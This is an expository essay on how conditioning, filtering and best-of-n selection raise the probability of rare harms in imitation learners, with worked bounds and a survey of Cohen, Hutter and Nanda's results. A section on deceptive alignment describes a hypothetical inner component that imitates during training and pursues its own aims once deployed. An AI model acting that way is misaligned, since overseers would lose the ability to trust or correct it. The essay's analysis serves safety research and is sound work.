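# How conditioning, filtering and selecting for outcomes weaken the safety guarantees of an imitator

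## What plain imitation guarantees, and what it leaves out

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by predicting what a person would do. Programmers collect examples of what someone did in various situations and adjust the program until it gives those actions a high probability. The program then chooses each action by sampling from its predictions. Large language models begin training in much this way, by learning to continue text as the people who wrote it did. The method interests safety researchers because a program that only reproduces a person's behaviour should do terrible things about as rarely as that person does. This guarantee weakens when users ask for something better than the person's ordinary work, and one can often calculate by how much.

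A hospital employs a careful software engineer who writes a patch whenever a fault report comes in. The hospital trains a model on years of these reports and her patches. She is the *demonstrator*, a term that also covers a group of people whose behaviour a model copies. The model is the *imitator*, as long as it only predicts what she would write. Given a new fault report, the imitator assigns a probability to every patch it might produce. Those probabilities make up the *reference distribution*, which is the distribution of outputs before anyone conditions the model or selects among the outputs.

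Some of those patches are unacceptable, for example because they corrupt patients' records. They form the *harm event*, which has probability $\delta$ under the reference distribution. Suppose that $\delta$ is 1 in 1,000. Other patches fix the fault and also halve the system's response time, as the hospital hopes. They form the *success event*, which has probability $p$, here 1 in 10. The hospital keeps backups and could tolerate one harmful patch in 100. That is ten times $\delta$, and this factor of ten is the hospital's *safety margin*.

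Imitation guarantees safety only if the demonstrator is safe, since a copy of a careless engineer is careless too. But *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the demonstrator reliably avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that she be trustworthy in every respect.

### The argument from being a poor imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to the worst harm event, human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept human extinction. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human, so anyone who thinks an advanced imitator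 would cause extinction has to explain carefully where the training goes wrong.

The premise about extinction is stronger than the one about taking control of humanity, because a person who accepts human extinction accepts their own death and their family's. Nobody has ever taken control of humanity, but nobody has ever been in a position to, so that record is poor evidence of what people would do if they could. If someone runs ten thousand copies of an imitator with access to everything, a faithful prediction of humans in that position may well include some tyrants. The same caution applies to the hospital, because the engineer's clean record covers only the faults she saw, with the permissions she had.

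Most of the article answers six arguments for the opposite conclusion, several of which suppose that part of the imitator takes control of the whole to pursue its own goals. Cohen and Hutter trace one argument to David Krueger, who suggested in 2019 that "accomplish X" is often a simpler description of behaviour than "accomplish X as a human would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might then settle on pursuing X optimally, which for almost any X involves seizing every available resource. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and no human has ever behaved optimally in that sense. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to make sure the paper turns out well. This seems right about plain imitation, but it depends on distinguishing human competence from unlimited competence, and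 a user who asks the imitator for better-than-human results has dropped that distinction.

Deceptive alignment, a worry that Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is harder to dismiss. In this scenario, a goal-directed component arises inside the network, imitates well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its own aims once the model is in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a component contributes nothing to prediction. Some other part of the network has to compute what the human would do, and the component merely approves the result, a job that "a rock could do". Training should therefore gradually remove the component and put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the network, and they include "probably" in their title for that reason.

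### The theorem of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda

The informal argument depends on the assumption that the imitator imitates well. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had earlier described a learner and proved something similar about it, even though the learner starts with no information about the demonstrator.

Earlier theory covered environments that restart, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash and can practise until its error rate is low. With only one car, the program can't practise this way, and a single mistake may put it in situations that its training data never covered. Cohen and colleagues drop the restarts, and with them the division between training and use. Their learner keeps consulting the demonstrator throughout its life, but less and less often.

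The learner keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. The list can be infinite if its entries can be numbered. For example, it could contain all programs that run in linear time, with more weight on the shorter ones. Whenever the demonstrator herself acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then chooses its next action as follows.

1. It keeps the leading models, meaning each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
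2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading model assigns.
3. It draws an action with those probabilities. Where the models disagree, the probabilities sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability $\theta$ it hands the decision to the demonstrator and learns from what she does.

Suppose two leading models of the hospital's engineer remain. One gives patch A a probability of 0.7 and patch B 0.3; the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The learner writes A with probability 0.6, writes B with probability 0.3, and asks the engineer with probability 0.1. If either model gave a harmful patch probability zero, the learner would never write it unaided.

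Asking for help is what makes the proof possible. If the true model of the engineer is among the leading ones, the lowest probability in the group cannot exceed the true one, so the learner never chooses an action by itself more often than she would. The only other way for the action to occur is that the learner asks and she picks it. Writing $\pi^i$ for the imitator's probabilities and $\pi^d$ for the demonstrator's, this gives

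$$\pi^i(a) \le (1+\theta)\,\pi^d(a).$$

At any single step, then, no action becomes more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it was under the demonstrator. Over a lifetime these factors multiply, so it matters that $\theta$ shrinks. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is at most

$$s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the prior weight of the true model. They also prove that the true model stays among the leading ones for ever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$.

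Now let $B$ be any bad event within the first $t$ steps. Let $P_d$ be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout, and $P_i$ the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays among the leading ones. The main theorem is

$$P_i \;\le\; \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_d} \;-\; 3\ln\ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{(t^2 s)^{1/3}}{3\,P_d^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}.$$

As an event's probability under the demonstrator approaches zero, so does the upper bound on its probability under the imitator. Allowing for the case where the true model drops out adds at most $\alpha/w$ to the bound.

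The ceiling falls very slowly as $P_d$ falls, because $P_d$ enters only through its logarithm. The problem is that $\theta$ is small only on average, and a rare event might be a run in which the learner has to keep asking for an unusually long time. With two possible actions, ten steps, a prior weight of one tenth on the true model and $\alpha$ at one thousandth, the ceiling drops below 1 only when the demonstrator's probability of the event is below about $10^{-16{,}000}$. The formula therefore rules out nothing at any level of risk that a hospital might care about.

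The learner may do far better in practice than its proven limit suggests. Cohen and colleagues tested it on an invented travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits on noticing that the recommendations no longer match their tastes. The learner had about half a million candidate models and 32,768 time steps. Over 20 runs it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client ever quit. For the same settings, the proven limit on the sum of $\theta^3$ exceeds $10^{44}$, far more than any run of that length could reach. So the theorem establishes that an imitator can keep unlikely events unlikely, but the evidence that it can do so with a practical number of requests for help is one toy example.

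Its assumptions are also demanding. The true demonstrator has to be on the list of candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often infeasible. The environment must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. And someone has to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the theorem, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the learner might have to ask too many questions. Suppose there are $N$ models, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong model differs from the rest. The learner cannot tell these decisions apart, so it must ask $N$ times. The number of questions thus grows with $1/w$, and for a model of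 a real person $w$ is astronomically small. Cohen granted this and added that the bound he had proved was even worse. He replied that wrong models rarely fit this pattern, because most would mispredict the first paragraph and the weight on the true model would rise quickly. That is plausible for wrong models in general, but less reassuring about models that go wrong only when it matters. For those, Cohen's answer implies that whether the number of questions is manageable depends on their weight relative to the true model.

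Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute such a learner. The simplest approach is therefore to start with an ideal imitator whose reference distribution is exactly the demonstrator's, and to treat the errors of real copies separately.

### Why people ask for more than imitation

Even the ideal imitator writes what the engineer would write on an ordinary day. Nine times in ten, that is an adequate patch that leaves the system as slow as before. The hospital would like every patch to be as good as the tenth, which makes the system faster, and eventually better than any she has written.

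It can ask in several ways. It can *condition* on success, drawing from the patches she would have written given that they turned out well. This moves the distribution by $\log(1/p)$, in a sense defined below. It can *prompt*, placing the fault report where excellent work would naturally come next, such as in a celebrated programmer's repository. It can *filter*, discarding every draft that fails a test. Or it can *rank*, generating many drafts and keeping the one with the highest score.

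None of these steps requires changing the model's parameters, and none looks dangerous. But some of the patches that halve the response time do so by skipping the check that protects the records. Such patches are very rare among all the engineer's patches but may not be among her fastest, which are the ones the hospital has just asked for.

The models that most people use in 2026 are no longer plain imitators. After the predictive stage, their developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's April 2026 documentation for GPT-5.5 attributes the reasoning of the company's models to this kind of training. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of its flagship, lists reinforcement learning alongside predictive pre-training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference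 data for the same purpose. So the safety of such a model cannot be inferred just from the safety of the people whose text it learned from. The imitation guarantee is still useful as a baseline. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* even describes the leading language models as reinforcement learners that are penalized for deviating from a purely predictive model.

### Three measures of a departure

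$Q$ is the reference distribution, and $P$ is the distribution after conditioning, prompting, filtering or ranking. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the engineer's patches come in only three kinds and that no patch is both excellent and harmful. The table compares two possible shifts with the reference distribution.

| | Reference | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 0.899 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
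| Excellent patch | 0.100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Harmful patch | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Density ratio cap | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0 | 0.53 | 10.3 |

The *density ratio cap* is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$, the greatest factor by which any output has become more likely. In the mild shift, excellent patches have become three times as likely and harmful ones ten times as likely, so the cap is 10.

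The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over samples from the new distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For the mild shift, the three terms are $0.69\ln(0.69/0.899)$, $0.30\ln 3$ and $0.01\ln 10$, or −0.183, 0.330 and 0.023. They add up to 0.17 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Harm is now ten times as likely, which uses up the hospital's whole safety margin, yet its term is the smallest in magnitude.

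The *chi-squared divergence* is the variance of the ratio under the reference distribution:

$$\chi^2(P\|Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}-1\right)^2.$$

Chi-squared squares the ratio where KL takes its logarithm, so a few very large ratios increase chi-squared much more than KL. From the mild shift to the severe one, KL roughly triples, while chi-squared grows almost twentyfold.

The choice of measure matters to anyone who knows the size of a shift and has to guess at the harm. Suppose an auditor learns just one of the numbers for the mild shift, and knows that $\delta$ is 0.001. From the cap she can conclude that harm is at most $10\,\delta$, or 1 per cent. From chi-squared she can conclude that it is at most $\delta+\sqrt{\chi^2\,\delta(1-\delta)}$, about 2.4 per cent. From KL she knows only that the new harm probability $h$ satisfies

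$$h\ln\frac{h}{\delta}+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-\delta}\le 0.17,$$

which leaves room for about 5.5 per cent. Only the cap assures her that the hospital is still within its limit.

KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ averages over what the system does now, so an output that was nearly impossible before and is common now counts heavily. If $P$ gives any probability to something that $Q$ rules out, the divergence is infinite. A finite limit on $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ therefore keeps impossible outcomes impossible, and *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* gives this as its reason for preferring it to other distances. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ averages over what the engineer used to do, so the harmful patch has a weight of 0.001 however common it has since become.

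Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a bound on KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator), the direction that protects against actions the demonstrator would never take. If the true model stays among the leading ones, this divergence over $t$ steps grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the average per step shrinks towards zero. Ordinary predictive training minimises KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) instead. It penalises a model for giving low probability to what the demonstrator did, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to things she would never do. A KL limit around a learned imitator can therefore fail where the same limit around the demonstrator would hold.

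## What it costs to condition on an event of probability p

The hospital wants only excellent patches. The simplest way to get one is to have the imitator write drafts until one is excellent and discard the rest. If $p$ is 1 in 10, each excellent patch takes ten drafts on average. The patches that are kept follow $Q_S$, the reference distribution conditioned on the success event $S$.

Conditioning changes the probabilities in a simple way. Patches outside $S$ drop to zero. Patches inside $S$ keep their proportions to one another, but they used to add up to $p$ and now have to add up to one, so each becomes $1/p$ times as likely:

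$$Q_S(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{p}\ \text{ for } x \text{ in } S,\qquad Q_S(x)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Every sample from the new distribution lies in $S$, where the density ratio is always $1/p$, so the KL divergence is the average of a constant:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|Q)=\sum_{x\in S}Q_S(x)\ln\frac1p=\ln\frac1p.$$

Conditioning on a success event of probability 1 in 10 therefore gives a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the original distribution, compared with 4.61 for 1 in 100 and 13.8 for 1 in a million. This divergence is also the natural logarithm of the average number of drafts the hospital has to generate for each one it keeps.

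The identity is exact when the patch alone determines whether it counts as a success. When success also depends on random factors, such as how busy the system was on the day of the measurement, conditioning multiplies a patch's probability by $s/p$, where $s$ is the probability that the patch succeeds. That factor is at most $1/p$, so the distribution of patches moves by at most $\ln(1/p)$.

### No method reaches the outcome for less

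The hospital might hope that a clever prompt or some retraining could deliver the same excellent patches with a smaller departure from the engineer's behaviour. It can't. Let $P$ be any distribution that produces a success every time, however the hospital arrived at it. Splitting the logarithm in two gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{x\in S}P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q_S(x)}+\sum_{x\in S}P(x)\ln\frac{Q_S(x)}{Q(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_S)+\ln\frac1p.$$

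A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions. So every method that guarantees success has a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ from the imitator, and only exact conditioning reaches that minimum. The minimum depends on the outcome the hospital demands, not on the method used to get it.

This is a special case of a result by Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*. Given a reference distribution and a convex set of alternatives, he calls the member of the set with the smallest KL divergence from the reference the *I-projection* of the reference onto the set, and he proves that there is never more than one. Here the set contains every distribution that makes success certain, and $Q_S$ is the projection. If we treat KL divergence as a squared distance, the equation above has the form of Pythagoras'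 theorem, for a triangle whose corners are the reference, $Q_S$ and any $P$ in the set, with the right angle at $Q_S$.

The same fact appears in papers from quite different fields. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) concerns databases of scanned text, where software assigns probabilities to many possible readings and the database keeps only some of them. The paper uses the fact to justify keeping the relative probabilities of the remaining readings unchanged. *Near log-convexity of measured heat in (discrete) time and consequences* (2018) includes the inequality as a lemma, and *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) states the projection result for generative models whose samples must all satisfy a constraint.

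A retrained model can easily move further from the reference distribution than the minimum. Suppose there are twenty excellent patches, all equally likely under the reference distribution, and the hospital's retrained model always writes the same one. That patch had a probability of 1 in 200, so the model is now $\ln 200$, or 5.30 nats, from the reference distribution. Always writing an excellent patch requires only 2.30 of these nats. The other 3.00 come from the loss of variety, which the hospital didn't ask for.

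The hospital can reduce the KL divergence from the imitator only by accepting some patches that are not excellent. Csiszar also covers constraints on an average, and his result implies that the way to raise the share of excellent patches to some level $a$ with the least divergence is to multiply the probability of each excellent patch by $a/p$ and that of each other patch by $(1-a)/(1-p)$. Raising the share to 90 per cent this way gives a divergence of 1.76 nats, compared with 2.30 for 100 per cent, and raising it to 30 per cent gives only 0.154. The mild shift in the earlier table also produced 30 per cent, but its divergence was 0.17 nats because it made harmful patches more likely as well.

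### Conditioning more than once

Suppose that the hospital also wants its fast patches to be short, so that reviewers can read them, and that 1 in 5 of the fast ones is. The second condition costs $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, on top of the 2.30 for speed. Together they cost 3.91 nats, which is $\ln 50$, and 1 patch in 50 is indeed both fast and short. With $T$ for the second event, the general rule is

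$$\ln\frac{1}{Q(S)}+\ln\frac{1}{Q(T\mid S)}=\ln\frac{1}{Q(S\cap T)}.$$

The order of the conditions doesn't affect the total, but it can change how much each step contributes. A second condition adds almost nothing to the total if the first nearly implies it, and a great deal if the first makes it very unlikely. Csiszar proves a more general version, in which projecting onto a set and then onto a smaller set inside it gives the same result as projecting directly onto the smaller set.

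However, the divergences from other kinds of shift don't simply add up. Suppose the hospital starts from the mild shift, at 0.17 nats, and discards everything except the excellent patches. That step has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.3)$, or 1.20 nats, which would bring a running total to 1.37. But the hospital now gets only excellent patches, and by the previous argument the divergence from the original distribution is at least 2.30 nats. The running total is too low because the second step keeps only the patches that the first step had already made more likely. Csiszar warns that his divergence is not a true distance, and this is one practical consequence. After a series of interventions, the hospital should compare the final distribution with the original one, unless it knows that every step was exact conditioning.

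### Three ceilings on harm

The figure of $\ln(1/p)$ nats measures how far conditioning moves the distribution, but the hospital needs to know whether it moves toward harm. The figure is the same whether the excellent patches are the safest that the engineer writes or the most dangerous. In either case, the density ratio cap, the chi-squared divergence and the KL divergence each give an upper bound on the new probability of harm, $h$.

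The ceiling from the density ratio cap takes one line. No patch has become more than $1/p$ times as likely, so the harmful patches together have not either:

$$h\le\frac{\delta}{p}.$$

For chi-squared, consider the density ratio under the reference distribution. It equals $1/p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so its mean is 1 and its variance, the chi-squared divergence, is $1/p-1$. The increase in harm, $h-\delta$, is the covariance between this ratio and a variable that equals 1 for harmful patches and 0 for the rest. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

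$$h\le\delta+\sqrt{\left(\frac1p-1\right)\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves an inequality of this kind for unsafe outputs that an automatic safety filter misses. The paper measures the shift from the distribution of outputs that pass the filter, and its inequality bounds decreases in harm as well as increases.

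The ceiling from KL starts by sorting all patches into two groups, harmful and harmless. Ignoring the differences within each group can't increase the divergence, so

$$h\ln\frac h\delta+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-\delta}\le\ln\frac1p.$$

This is the inequality that the auditor used earlier. To get a formula for $h$, expand the logarithms. The left side becomes $h\ln(1/\delta)$, plus a small positive term, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $h$. That entropy is at most $\ln 2$. Dropping the small term and rearranging gives

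$$h\le\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln 2}{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, prove this as a lemma about any two distributions, with the divergence in place of $\ln(1/p)$. They use it to show that a learning algorithm whose output reveals little about its training examples will rarely do much worse on new examples than on those. They work in bits, so their version has 1 where this one has $\ln 2$.

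To compare the ceilings, suppose the hospital asks for patches that cut the response time by 90%, which only 1 patch in 100 does. Suppose also that it worries about a worse harm, a patch that deletes all the patients' records and their backups, and that one in a million of the engineer's patches would do this. The middle row of the table shows this case, between the hospital's original figures and a case in which the harm is a million times rarer still.

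| Success, $p$ | Harm, $\delta$ | Ceiling from the cap | Ceiling from chi-squared | Ceiling from KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a trillion | 0.00000001% | 0.001% | 19% |

All three upper bounds hold for the same conditioned distribution, so the hospital can use the lowest, which is $\delta/p$ whenever harm is rarer than success.

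The hospital tolerates ten times the engineer's rate of harm, and conditioning on a 1-in-10 event can raise that rate by at most a factor of ten, so the ceiling in the top row is exactly the tolerated 1 per cent. In nats, the hospital's safety margin is $\ln 10$, and its original request for excellent patches uses all of it. If the hospital also insists on short patches, the probability of success falls to 1 in 50 and the ceiling rises to 5 per cent. Harm might still be below 1 per cent, but the ceiling no longer guarantees it.

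The ceiling also depends on what the hospital counts as one output. Over a year of 100 fault reports, conditioning each patch on a 1-in-10 success amounts to 230 nats in all. Treating the year as a single event with probability $10^{-100}$ would give a ceiling far above 1, which is uninformative. If each patch has no effect on the next, the hospital can apply the ceiling to one patch at a time. Each patch then has at most a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, and the chance of at least one harmful patch in the year is at most 63 per cent. Without conditioning, that chance would have been about 10 per cent.

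### Why a KL figure alone guarantees so little

The ceiling of 38 per cent is very nearly the lowest that anyone can prove from KL alone, because some distribution 4.61 nats from the reference produces patches that delete the records about 38 per cent of the time. It makes those patches some 380,000 times as likely and multiplies the probability of everything else by 0.62.

Exact conditioning on a 1-in-100 event has the same KL divergence, but it makes every surviving patch exactly 100 times as likely. No other distribution at that divergence has a smaller maximum density ratio, because KL divergence is the average of the log density ratio, and an average can't exceed the largest value. Someone who knows only that the KL divergence is 4.61 nats can't tell which of the two distributions the hospital is running. The chi-squared divergence would show which, since it is 99 for conditioning and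 about 146,000 for the distribution that deletes the records.

How much this matters depends on how rare the harm is. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026), which is mainly about training on successful episodes, derives this dependence for a single decision. The original policy takes one rare action with probability $\delta$ and splits the rest equally among several common actions. A fixed limit on the divergence between the original policy and a new one determines the highest probability that the new policy can give the rare action. As $\delta$ shrinks, this highest probability falls in proportion to $\sqrt\delta$ if the limit is on chi-squared, but only in proportion to $1/\ln(1/\delta)$ if it is on KL.

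This is because raising the rare action's probability from $\delta$ to $h$ adds about $h^2/\delta$ to chi-squared but only $h\ln(h/\delta)$ to KL. For a given limit on chi-squared, $h$ therefore has to shrink in proportion to $\sqrt\delta$. In KL, the ratio $h/\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm, so even when $h$ is a million times $\delta$, the change adds only about $13.8h$.

With a limit of 1 on each divergence, the probability of a one-in-a-million action can rise to about 0.1 per cent under chi-squared and 9.5 per cent under KL. If the action starts at one in a trillion, these maximums fall to 0.0001 per cent and 4.3 per cent. Making the demonstrator a million times less likely to take the action therefore lowers the maximum probability about a thousandfold under a chi-squared limit, but only roughly twofold under a KL limit.

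The same problem appears when we ask how careful the engineer must be. Suppose the hospital conditions on a 1-in-100 success and wants an assurance that harm stays below 1 per cent. With the density ratio cap, the engineer must cause that harm at most once in 10,000 patches. With chi-squared, the limit is about one in a million. With KL alone, $\delta$ must be below about $10^{-202}$, which no record of anyone's work could establish.

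This matters because people usually measure shifts by KL, not by the density ratio cap. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) describes the standard practice of training a language model to score highly on a reward while keeping it close to a reference model in KL divergence. He also cites Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the probability of any event changes by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This bound is even less useful for rare harms, because it doesn't depend on $\delta$ and it exceeds 1 beyond 2 nats. For small shifts, the two-group inequality is much tighter than either Pinsker's inequality or the simplified formula with $\ln 2$. At 0.02 nats, with $\delta$ at one in a million, it limits the probability of harm to about 0.3 per cent, while Pinsker's inequality allows 10 per cent and the simplified formula allows 5.

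Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that developers should replace the KL penalty with one that includes chi-squared, which takes a one-line change to a common training method. They study models trained against a reward estimated from a limited set of human preferences. Such a model can drift towards answers that the data hardly covered, where the estimate is unreliable, and they show that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Their analysis relies on a *coverage coefficient*, the density ratio of the new distribution to the original, averaged over samples from the new one. It equals chi-squared plus one, and for exact conditioning it is $1/p$. Their theorem is about errors in an estimated reward, not a fixed harm event, but the weakness is the same, since a KL penalty grows too little when very rare outputs become common.

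Chi-squared shares the advantage of KL described earlier, since a finite limit on either one ensures that outcomes impossible for the demonstrator are also impossible for the imitator. The two differ on outcomes that are very unlikely but possible, which include nearly all of a human demonstrator's worst mistakes.

### How much harm actually changes

A ceiling covers the worst case, and conditioning often leaves harm far below it. By Bayes' rule, writing $H$ for the harm event,

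$$h=\delta\times\frac{P(S\mid H)}{P(S)}.$$

Russo derives the same formula for single actions. Conditioning multiplies the probability of harm by the share of harmful patches that count as successes, divided by $p$. That share is at most 1, so the probability of harm after conditioning is again at most $\delta/p$, and it equals $\delta/p$ when every harmful patch counts as a success.

The ratio can vary widely, as the example of the patch that deletes the records shows. In each case below, $p$ is 1 in 100, $\delta$ is 1 in a million, and $\ln(1/p)$ is 4.61 nats.

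1. Harm has nothing to do with success. The patch contains a clean-up script with a mistyped folder name, and patches with that mistake are no more likely to be fast than any others. One in 100 of them meets the target, so the multiplier is 1 and harm stays at one in a million.
2. Harm helps success. An empty database answers very quickly, so every patch that deletes the records meets the target for speed. The multiplier is 100, and harm rises to 1 in 10,000, exactly at the ceiling.
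3. Harm prevents success. The hospital counts a patch as a success only if the system is fast and can still find a known patient's record. Patches that delete everything fail this test, so the multiplier is zero.

The last two cases differ in how the hospital defined success, so $\ln(1/p)$ is not a measure of danger. A stricter definition lowers $p$, but it can make the imitator safer if harmful patches tend to fail the added requirement.

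When one conditioning step follows another, their distances in nats add and their effects on the probability of harm multiply. In the hospital example, we keep the original figures but now allow a patch to be both excellent and harmful. Suppose that 6 in 10 of the patches that corrupt records also halve the response time. Conditioning on speed then multiplies the probability of harm by 6, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Now the hospital adds a strict test of the records, which 1 in 5 of the fast patches passes but only 1 in 100 of the fast and harmful ones. This multiplies the probability of harm by 0.01/0.2, or one twentieth, which reduces it to 0.03 per cent. The second step moves the distribution another 1.61 nats from the engineer's, yet harm is now less likely than under plain imitation.

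Passing a filter is also an event of some probability $q$, so any harmful output that passes becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before. Wachi and colleagues give a bound of this form. Their filter assigns each output a safety score between 0 and 1 and accepts those that score at least $b$. An unsafe output should score 0, so the score of any unsafe output that passes is wrong by at least $b$. If the average squared error over the reference distribution is $\varepsilon^2$, the unsafe outputs that pass make up at most $\varepsilon^2/b^2$ of that distribution, and at most $\varepsilon^2/(b^2q)$ of what remains after filtering. At a given level of error, the guarantee is therefore weaker for a filter that rejects nearly everything.

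To use the multiplier, the hospital has to know how often harmful patches meet the speed target, so it needs harmful patches to examine. A careful engineer writes very few. If one in a million of the imitator's drafts deletes the records, the hospital would have to inspect about a million drafts to find one, and one is too few to estimate what share would meet the target. It could ask someone to write destructive patches and count how many meet the target, but sabotage may not resemble the engineer's mistakes. The hospital should plan for the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 unless it understands how such a patch would work well enough to rule out a connection between deleting the records and meeting the target. It can do this when the success test includes looking up a record, because the lookup would fail if the records were gone.

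## Drawing n samples and keeping the best

Instead of a fixed standard that a patch either meets or fails, the hospital can use a score. It measures how much each draft cuts the response time and applies a procedure called *best-of-n*:

1. The imitator writes $n$ drafts for the same fault report, independently of one another.
2. A program scores each draft.
3. The hospital installs the draft with the highest score and discards the rest.

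The number $n$ has to include every draft that anyone compared, even those that a programmer regenerated by hand without keeping count.

We assume for now that the score correctly measures the quality the hospital wants, though a high-scoring patch may still be harmful. If the score is faulty, drawing more drafts can make the results worse. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 drafts.

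### The distribution of the winning draft

Let $F(x)$ be the share of the reference distribution that scores no higher than patch $x$. A patch that is faster than nine tenths of the engineer's patches has $F=0.9$. Suppose that no two patches tie and that each individual patch is very rare. Then $x$ wins if one of the $n$ drafts is $x$ and the other $n-1$ all score lower. Any of the $n$ drafts could be the one, so

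$$P(x)=n\,F(x)^{n-1}\,Q(x).$$

The density ratio is therefore $nF^{n-1}$, which depends only on a patch's rank. With ten drafts, the median patch becomes about one fiftieth as likely as before, a patch at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely, and the fastest becomes ten times as likely. No patch can become more than $n$ times as likely, so the density ratio cap is $n$.

The winner can be harmful only if at least one of the drafts is, which gives a ceiling on the new probability of harm:

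$$h\le 1-(1-\delta)^n\le n\delta.$$

Harm reaches this ceiling when every harmful patch scores higher than every harmless one, as might happen if the harmful patches run faster because they empty the database. If harmful patches are neither faster nor slower than the rest, harm stays at $\delta$ for any $n$.

When the harmful patches are neither the fastest nor the slowest, the probability of harm can rise and then fall as $n$ grows. Suppose that they all sit near the 90th percentile for speed. Compared with plain imitation, keeping the fastest of ten drafts makes harm 3.9 times as likely, but keeping the fastest of a hundred makes it about 340 times less likely, because some harmless draft is almost certain to be faster than the harmful ones. The hospital can't rely on this reduction without knowing where the harmful patches rank.

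### The size of the shift

The rank $F$ of an ordinary draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's rank, which we call $u$, has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\ln u$ under that density is $-1/n$. The KL divergence is the average log density ratio over winners, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n+(n-1)\left(-\frac1n\right)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is less than the logarithm of the cap, by almost one nat when $n$ is large, because the selected sample is usually near, but not at, the very top of the reference distribution.

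Mroueh derives similar formulas for several other measures. The chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which is close to $n/2$ for large $n$. He also covers the *Rényi divergences*, a family with an adjustable order $\alpha$ that gives large density ratios more weight as $\alpha$ rises:

$$D_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At $\alpha=2$ it is the logarithm of chi-squared plus one, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it approaches $\ln n$, the logarithm of the cap. Hölder's inequality turns each order into a ceiling on harm,

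$$h\le \frac{n}{(\alpha(n-1)+1)^{1/\alpha}}\;\delta^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

With 16 drafts and $\delta$ at 1 in 1,000, an auditor who knows only the KL divergence has to allow for a harm probability of about 36 per cent. Using the Rényi divergence of order 2 instead reduces this to 9.1 per cent, and order 10 reduces it to 1.9 per cent. The hospital knows $n$, so it should use $1-(1-\delta)^n$, which gives 1.6 per cent.

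### Harm can grow much faster than quality

The table gives these quantities for four values of $n$. The last column shows how many standard deviations the winning score is above the average if scores are normally distributed.

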